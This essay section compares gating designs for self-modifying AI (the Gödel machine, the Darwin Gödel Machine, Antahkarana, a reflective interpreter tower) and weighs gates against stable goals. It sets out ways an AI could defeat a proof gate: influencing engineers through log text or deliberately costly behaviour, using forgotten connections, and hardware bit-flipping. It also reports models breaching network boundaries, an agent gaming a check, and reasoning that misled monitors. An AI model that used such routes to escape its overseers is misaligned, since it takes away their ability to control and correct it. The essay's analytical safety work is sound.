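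## How do existing systems gate changes to themselves?

Computer scientists have designed several systems that rewrite their own code, and each needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, requires a proof that a rewrite is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine, built in 2025, tests its rewrites instead. Antahkarana, a 2026 platform for running AI agents, also uses tests, but its developer used a program to check the decision rule exhaustively. Amin's reflective tower, also from 2026, requires proofs and allows changes even to the rules that approve rewrites.

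| Design | What may change | Evidence required | Can the system change its own gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its software | A proof that switching has higher expected utility than not switching | Yes, with the same kind of proof |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, but not the language model inside it | Coding tests | No |
| Antahkarana | Its policy rules and its ways of solving tasks | Better test results, and resistance to simulated attacks | No |
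| Reflective tower | The rules by which programs run | A Lean proof that existing behaviour stays the same | Yes, through the gate one level up |

### A machine that may rewrite everything

The machine that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes starts with two programs. One acts in the world by some ordinary method, which may be a poor one. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of a "target theorem":

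u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t).

When it finds both before time t, the replacement takes over. The replacement may overwrite everything except a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

A few built-in instructions determine what can go into a proof, much as LCF's kernel does. One adds an axiom, another applies a rule of inference, and a third records part of the machine's memory as a theorem so that the machine can use what it has observed. But the machine can rewrite these instructions, as well as the axioms about the environment and the utility function. Guaranteed-safe AI keeps the corresponding parts (the checker, the world model and the specification) outside the AI.

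Schmidhuber argues that the machine could not adopt a new utility function that promises enormous rewards for nothing, because it would judge the change by its present utility function. Chasing imaginary rewards would score badly by that function, so no sound proof would support the switch. This is a good argument that the machine has no incentive to change its goals, which is half of what the Friendly AI researchers wanted.

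The other half is the machine's trust in its own later reasoning. The right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of not switching. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so that value depends on every rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that, if the axioms are consistent, carrying out a rewrite that has a proof is better than waiting for another one. He also argues that an early rewrite can't lead to destructive later ones, because its proof must already have taken them into account.

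That is right about any rewrite that has such a proof, but the proof may not exist if the new version will also rewrite itself. Suppose the machine runs the town's pump and evaluates a rewrite that would double the speed of part of its proof searcher. Schmidhuber suggests that the benefit may be easy to prove. The natural argument is that the faster version will find good rewrites sooner, but the machine can prove only that its later rewrites will have proofs. To conclude that they will be good, it needs the statement "if a target theorem has a proof, it is true", which is an instance of the soundness schema. If its theory were inconsistent, a faster search might only lead it sooner to a rewrite that leaves the pump off permanently. With a finite lifetime and a predictable environment, the machine could in principle simulate both futures to the end, but that would take at least as long as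 the futures themselves.

This is the Löbian obstacle, which Fallenstein and Soares found in the Gödel machine. They also found that the machine can't prove any rewrite strictly better than carrying on. They noted that it could still rewrite itself into versions with weaker theories, but thought this undesirable.

One of Schmidhuber's examples escapes both problems. Suppose the highest possible reward comes from pressing a lever at every step, and the machine is in the middle of a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Switching to a simple lever-pressing program earns the maximum from then on, while waiting loses at least one step's reward, which no later reward can make up. The proof that switching is better doesn't depend on the truth of any future proof. But the example works only because the lever-pressing program has no decisions left to make, and Schmidhuber remarks that in such an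 environment the machine may well delete its proof searcher.

People outside the machine can assume that its axioms are consistent, as Schmidhuber does, but this may not be enough. If a program can only approximate the two utilities more and more closely, the target theorem is the Σ<sub>1</sub> statement that, at some level of precision, the first utility is clearly larger. A consistent theory can prove false Σ<sub>1</sub> statements, so people would have to believe that the theory is Σ<sub>1</sub>-sound and that its axioms about the environment are true.

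In October 2013 a working version was still being built. MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013) is an interview with one of its builders, who was consulting MIRI on the work.

### Scores in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proven to be improvements. For instance, whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. They therefore make the change first and then measure the result.

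Their agents consist of a language model that never changes and some Python code that tells it how to work and gives it tools. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
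3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

In the last step, an agent that scores lower than its parent can still join the archive and have descendants. The line that led to the best agent on one benchmark includes two such drops. Accepting worse agents isn't reckless here because the old agents stay available and everything runs in a sandbox, so a bad change wastes only some computing time. A gate on a real pump must be stricter, because restoring the old setting doesn't undo an overflow.

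After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests changes to existing Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit individual passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer language model into the SWE-bench agents, the first agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best solved 59.5%, so the gains did not depend only on quirks of the old model. In a comparison where the first agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed.

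The Polyglot results also show a weakness of judging agents by their scores, because picking the highest scorer on a small test partly selects for luck. During the run, the system tested agents on at most 50 Polyglot tasks. The best agent scored 38.0% on those tasks but 30.7% on the whole benchmark, while the first agent's two scores were almost identical. In a separate experiment with a different goal, one agent earned a perfect score by satisfying the check without solving the underlying problem.

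Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems might include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. Their agents already have no access to the procedure that maintains the archive and picks the parents. But the researchers fixed that procedure to save computing time, not for safety, and they also propose letting later versions rewrite it.

Even without proofs, the design needs a reason to trust a successor's later changes. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding tests is also better at improving itself, since improving itself is a coding task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, found that this is often not the case. Its method therefore rates an agent by the test scores of the agent's descendants. Letting a successor make changes and seeing how they turn out is one way to deal with changes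 nobody can predict. It is acceptable in a sandbox, where a bad descendant does no harm.

### A judge that the improver cannot edit

Antahkarana's main safety rule resembles the pump's gate. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) explains that no action can take effect without a single-use token that a control component issues for that action. However, the control component decides whether to issue a token based on a risk score, while the pump's gate requires a proof.

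The system may adjust its own policy, for example by blocking a category of actions or lowering the risk score at which it alerts someone. The program that proposes these adjustments writes them in a language with no terms for the tests they must pass, so it can't express a change to those tests. An adjustment that makes the policy stricter can take effect automatically if it passes the tests, but any loosening needs a person's approval. In Soni's demonstration, the system tightened its policy by lowering its alert threshold from 0.80 to 0.59. This rule is cautious, but a system that only ever tightens its policy could end up allowing almost nothing.

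The system may also adopt new ways of solving tasks, and a separate gate decides which to keep. The gate has to satisfy five invariants, which are conditions that must hold for every decision it makes:

- It adopts a change only after a strict, verified gain, and only if the change has survived simulated attacks.
- The part of the system that proposes changes cannot edit the acceptance criteria.
- One step is enough to undo any adopted change.
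- The tests must not all be old ones, because the system may have adapted to them.
- Externally verified correctness decides, whatever the model reports about its own confidence.

A checking program confirmed that all five invariants hold for each of the 72 inputs the gate can receive. Soni also wrote five faulty versions of the gate, one for each invariant, and the program found the fault in every one. This matters because a buggy checker might approve everything.

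In a trial with a small language model, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70% after the gate adopted a strategy that the system had proposed. The gate rejected one candidate that was more confident but not more accurate, and another that was less accurate. It adopted nothing on types of task that a model could already solve.

The gate has only 72 possible inputs, so each must be a very coarse summary of a candidate. The exhaustive check shows that the gate's output is correct for each summary, but a summary may be wrong. The check doesn't cover the learned parts of the system, which estimate risk and generate answers. It also leaves out much of the code that proposes changes, because the checker examines a simplified model of the gate's logic. Soni adds that the rise to 70% comes from a single run, that all the tests are Soni's own, and that the main safety rules have held through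 six releases but could still fail in a future one.

A change can also satisfy the first invariant by luck, because the invariant sets no minimum gain. Suppose the old and new versions each have an even chance of answering any question correctly. On a test of 100 questions, the new version will score higher about 47% of the time. A gate that required only a higher score would adopt nearly half of such useless changes, and could adopt slightly harmful ones almost as often.

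Antahkarana's gate is fixed for the system it evaluates, but not for Soni, who kept adding tests as the platform grew, from 122 to 563. No gate inside the platform checked whether the added tests were good.

### Gates above gates

In the reflective tower, programs can also change the gates. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs by following rules about what each expression means. In a tower of interpreters, the user's program is at level 0, the interpreter running it is at level 1, the interpreter running that one is at level 2, and so on. Earlier languages let a program change the rules its own interpreter followed, which made programs very hard to reason about. Amin cites Mitchell Wand's result that, when programs have one form of this ability, two expressions are sure to be interchangeable only if they differ only in their variable names.

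In Amin's tower, a change to the rules must come with a Lean proof that it is a conservative extension, meaning that it adds new behaviour while keeping what already worked. In the tower's notation, (+ 1 2) applies addition to 1 and 2 and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) would apply the number 2 to 3 and 4, which ordinarily makes no sense. A program can give it a meaning:

1. From level 0, the program asks to change the level 1 rule that governs how things apply to their arguments. Under the new rule, a number applied to other numbers multiplies them all together.
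2. It submits a proof that the new rule is a conservative extension.
3. Lean's kernel accepts the proof, and the gate between levels 0 and 1 installs the rule.
4. The expression (2 3 4) now gives 24, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3.

Another program might request a change that doubles every numerical result. Then (+ 1 2) would give 6, so the change is not a conservative extension and no valid proof can show that it is. The gate rejects the change before it takes effect.

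Löb's theorem causes no trouble here because the proof only compares two sets of rules, as the upgrade proofs in a chain of checkers do. An extension of an extension also extends the original rules, so the original behaviour survives any number of changes.

A conservative extension can still be dangerous. Suppose the town's pump controller runs in the tower, and a faulty formula reads (4 5 6) instead of (+ 4 5 6). Under the old rules, this causes an error, and the last approved setting stays in force. Under the new rules, it gives a switching point of 120, and the pump keeps running until the tank overflows. For a pump, the gate would need a policy about water levels as well as one about old results.

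The tower allows that kind of change too. The policy of the gate between levels 0 and 1 is stored at level 1, and a program can change it by going through the gate between levels 1 and 2. That gate's policy is stored at level 2 and can be changed through the next gate up. Suppose a program proposes that changes at level 0 need only pass a simple check of data types, with no proof about old results. If the proposal were accepted, the request to double every number might get through. Whether the gate between levels 1 and 2 would stop the proposal depends on that gate's policy, which another program may already have weakened.

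Adding another gate above the top one can't solve the problem, because the new gate has a policy that also needs protecting. Amin's answer is that only the mechanical kernel remains trusted. Lean's kernel checks the proofs for the gates, and programs in the tower can't change it. The kernel does change, as it did repeatedly in the summer of 2026, but only when Lean's developers publish a new version and someone outside the tower installs it. However, the kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the statement a policy requires, even if the policy is careless. Someone outside the tower therefore has to choose initial policies that no sequence of permitted changes can undermine. Amin leaves open how to reason about such towers in general, and which combinations of system and gate cannot work at all.

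## Does the AI behind the gate still need stable goals?

The town's engineers can change the pump's gate, just as people outside Amin's tower can replace its kernel. An AI that can't change the proof checker itself might still want the engineers to replace the checker with a laxer one. Guaranteed-safe AI researchers and tiling researchers disagree about how much that matters.

### A proof that leaves the goals out

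The AI's goals aren't part of the pump's certificate. Suppose training has left the AI with the single aim of using as little electricity as possible. It would prefer to leave the pump off, but a consistent theory contains no proof that this is safe, so the AI must choose the setting that uses the least electricity among those it can prove safe. An AI that cared about the town would face the same test. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore call their approach "agnostic" about how the AI at the core came about and which methods people use to contain it.

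They have good reasons for not relying on goals. Even if designers specify the right goal, training may produce an AI that pursues another one. For example, an AI that learns from human approval could earn the highest reward by seizing control of whatever provides the reward. Tests may not reveal this, because an AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Someone could also plant a trigger for bad behaviour that cryptography makes very hard to find.

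Demski shares the worry but draws a different conclusion. In 2024 he argued that if an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its makers are in effect fighting it, because they have to keep denying it that chance. Demski and colleagues want an AI to have no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by changing itself or by manipulating people. As a precaution, they would want to show that even an AI that seems unable to modify itself has no such motive.

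The electricity-saving AI is in such a fight with the town. The fight does no harm as long as the gate's assumptions hold no matter what the AI does, because the guarantee then covers every possible output. The proof assumes that everything the AI does to the world goes through the gate, that the hardware behaves as modelled, and that the AI's approved outputs don't lead the people in charge of the gate to weaken it.

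### Effects that go around the gate

The gate checks a setting and a certificate, but the AI also decides when to submit them and what to write in submissions that fail. If the checker rejects fifty certificates in a row, an engineer will open the log to find out why and will read whatever the AI wrote there. Nobody has proved anything about that text. The town could delete rejected submissions unread, but faults would then be harder to diagnose.

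The AI also runs before anyone puts it behind the gate. Developers often train an AI by letting it act, sometimes with software tools, and scoring the results. So even people who don't care how an AI was made need a boundary around its training.

Boundaries failed at two companies in 2026. In September, Anthropic assessed several incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

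OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent had got past the company's restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by no longer giving frontier models internet access during training.

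Both companies' boundaries restricted network access but did not require a proof certificate before a message could leave, so the incidents are no evidence that an AI can fool a proof checker. They do show that people can be wrong about whether a boundary is closed, in one case for months. If the town's AI had a second, forgotten cable to the pump, it could bypass the gate even though every certificate would still be valid.

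The companies were not close to having such proofs either. OpenAI wants a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

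Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, which supports building better boundaries. It adds that a model should also behave well when other layers of protection fail, which is close to Demski's view. But stable goals alone would not have helped. The models pursued their assigned exercises recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Anthropic found no sign that they pursued anything else or tried to evade oversight. An AI with a perfectly stable goal that takes no account of bystanders could be just as reckless.

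### Hardware as a way in

A proof about the checker's program applies only if the computer runs the program as written. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory cells many thousands of times in quick succession, until electrical disturbance flips bits in a neighbouring row.

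In principle, an AI could write a certificate that makes the pump's checker do this to the row that holds its verdict. The gate would then release the setting even though the certificate is invalid and the checker's code is correct. Rechecking the proof on a second machine may not stop this attack if both machines have the same kind of memory.

Dalrymple and colleagues favour building systems from simple parts, such as sensors and memory devices, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification. A protocol would reveal failure or tampering. If someone tampered with a sensor, for example, it would erase its secret keys, so the attacker couldn't use them to pass off false readings as genuine.

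Research on goals doesn't remove the need to assume that the hardware runs the software faithfully. Demski and colleagues make this assumption when they leave hardware out of their description of an agent. It would still help if the AI had no wish to defeat its safeguards, because people would then have to worry only about accidental faults and other attackers.

### The people who can change the gate

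Suppose the electricity-saving AI can't send anyone a message. It submits efficient settings without valid certificates, which the gate rejects, and wasteful settings with valid ones, which the gate approves. After a year of high bills, the engineers may conclude that requiring proofs costs the town too much and relax the requirement. The AI would have wasted some electricity in the hope of saving far more later. Or it could propose excellent settings for ten years, until the town decides that the gate is a needless expense.

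Every setting the gate approves in these stories keeps the tank within its limits while that setting is in force. Definition 3.1 covers the danger in principle, because the gate's removal is a future effect that matters to the specification. But to include that effect, the world model would have to describe how the engineers decide what to trust.

The town could forbid all changes to the gate, but then nobody could fix bugs in the checker. It could instead allow a change only if the reason for it is unrelated to the AI's performance and several people approve it after a waiting period. These rules would make the engineers harder to influence, but nobody can prove by how much.

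Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that the reasoning can mislead them. The monitors would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. Because the monitors were automated, this result doesn't show how an engineer would have judged the same text.

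Demski and colleagues address this problem from the AI's side. They hope that tiling theorems will eventually cover an AI's trust in people as well as in its successors. An AI with this kind of trust doesn't encourage, obstruct or manipulate people who set out to modify it. If it also took this attitude toward the gate, it would have no reason to run up the town's bills.

The attitude would also have to last, and Demski and colleagues doubt that desirable properties generally persist on their own. Suppose an AI leaves the engineers alone because it believes they have good judgment. If it later learns something that removes this belief, it may start to interfere. An argument that the attitude will last must therefore also show that the belief will last. So the stability of the AI's goals and beliefs matters even if the AI never rewrites its own code. Demski and colleagues admit that tiling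 theorems, including their own probabilistic ones, are still far from offering significant practical advice on this.

### Motive and opportunity

We can put the disagreement in terms of two probabilities. Let g be the chance that the AI has a motive to defeat the gate, and b the chance that it succeeds if it has one. Leaving accidents aside, the chance that the AI defeats the gate is

g × b.

If b is zero, g makes no difference, so it is safe to be agnostic about goals. Demski worries that b may be large for an AI much smarter than its makers. If g is one in five and b is one in ten, the risk is 2%, and halving either number halves it. Work on either goals or gates therefore reduces the risk, unless one of the numbers is already close to zero.

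People can learn more about b than about g. Engineers can search for forgotten cables, test memory chips and pay experts to attack the gate. Nobody has a comparable way to inspect an AI's motives. But b depends on how capable the AI is, so a gate that has withstood one AI for years may not withstand a more capable successor.

### How often will the AI change?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how quickly more capable replacements may arrive. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had access to internal data from Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

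The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong.

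METR measured how fast the models' abilities were growing, not how often anyone replaces a system. As a rough illustration, suppose the town replaces its AI whenever a new one is better by a fixed amount, and that this used to happen every 26 weeks. The town would then replace its AI about every 19 weeks at 1.4 times the earlier pace, every 13 weeks at twice the pace, and every nine weeks at 2.9 times the pace.

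A new AI needs no new proofs, but the engineers should reassess whether it could exploit the hardware or something missing from the world model. If this review takes ten weeks, they can finish it before the next upgrade when upgrades come twice as fast as before, but not when they come 2.9 times as fast.

They could ask an AI to do the review faster. That AI would write a report for the people who control the gate, and it is very hard to prove that such a report is safe. The town would then have to rely on the reviewing AI's goals or find people with enough time to check its work.

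### Gates for narrow jobs, stable goals for the rest

A middle position is to put AI behind a gate for narrow tasks and study goal stability for systems that will act without a gate. One suitable task, an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, is translating a program from the language C into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The gate requires proof that the new program does the same thing as the old one and lacks certain kinds of vulnerability. Nobody has to follow the AI's advice, and if the gate rejects a translation, people can keep using the old program.

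Narrow training could add protection. Dalrymple and colleagues would train their theorem-proving AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it knew little about the outside world and had less potential to seek power. But the approach would then no longer be agnostic about how the AI was made. Narrow training may also be hard in practice, because ARIA expects frontier models to take over such work, and those models know a great deal about people, networks and hardware attacks.

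Other AIs will act without a gate, either because nobody can write an adequate specification for their work or because their owners don't want the expense. Research on goal stability matters most for these systems, but the field is small. In 2024 Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling before and was still working on it, and Demski and colleagues describe their 2025 results as preliminary sketches. If AI research keeps accelerating, powerful ungated systems may arrive well before the theory is ready.

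The middle position also assumes that the gated and ungated AIs are separate. But a town might use one general model both to propose pump settings through the gate and to answer the engineers' emails. If that model has a motive to remove the gate, it can argue for removing it in the emails. The engineers would have to keep that model, and any other AI likely to share its goals, out of decisions about the gate, or find good reasons to trust those goals.
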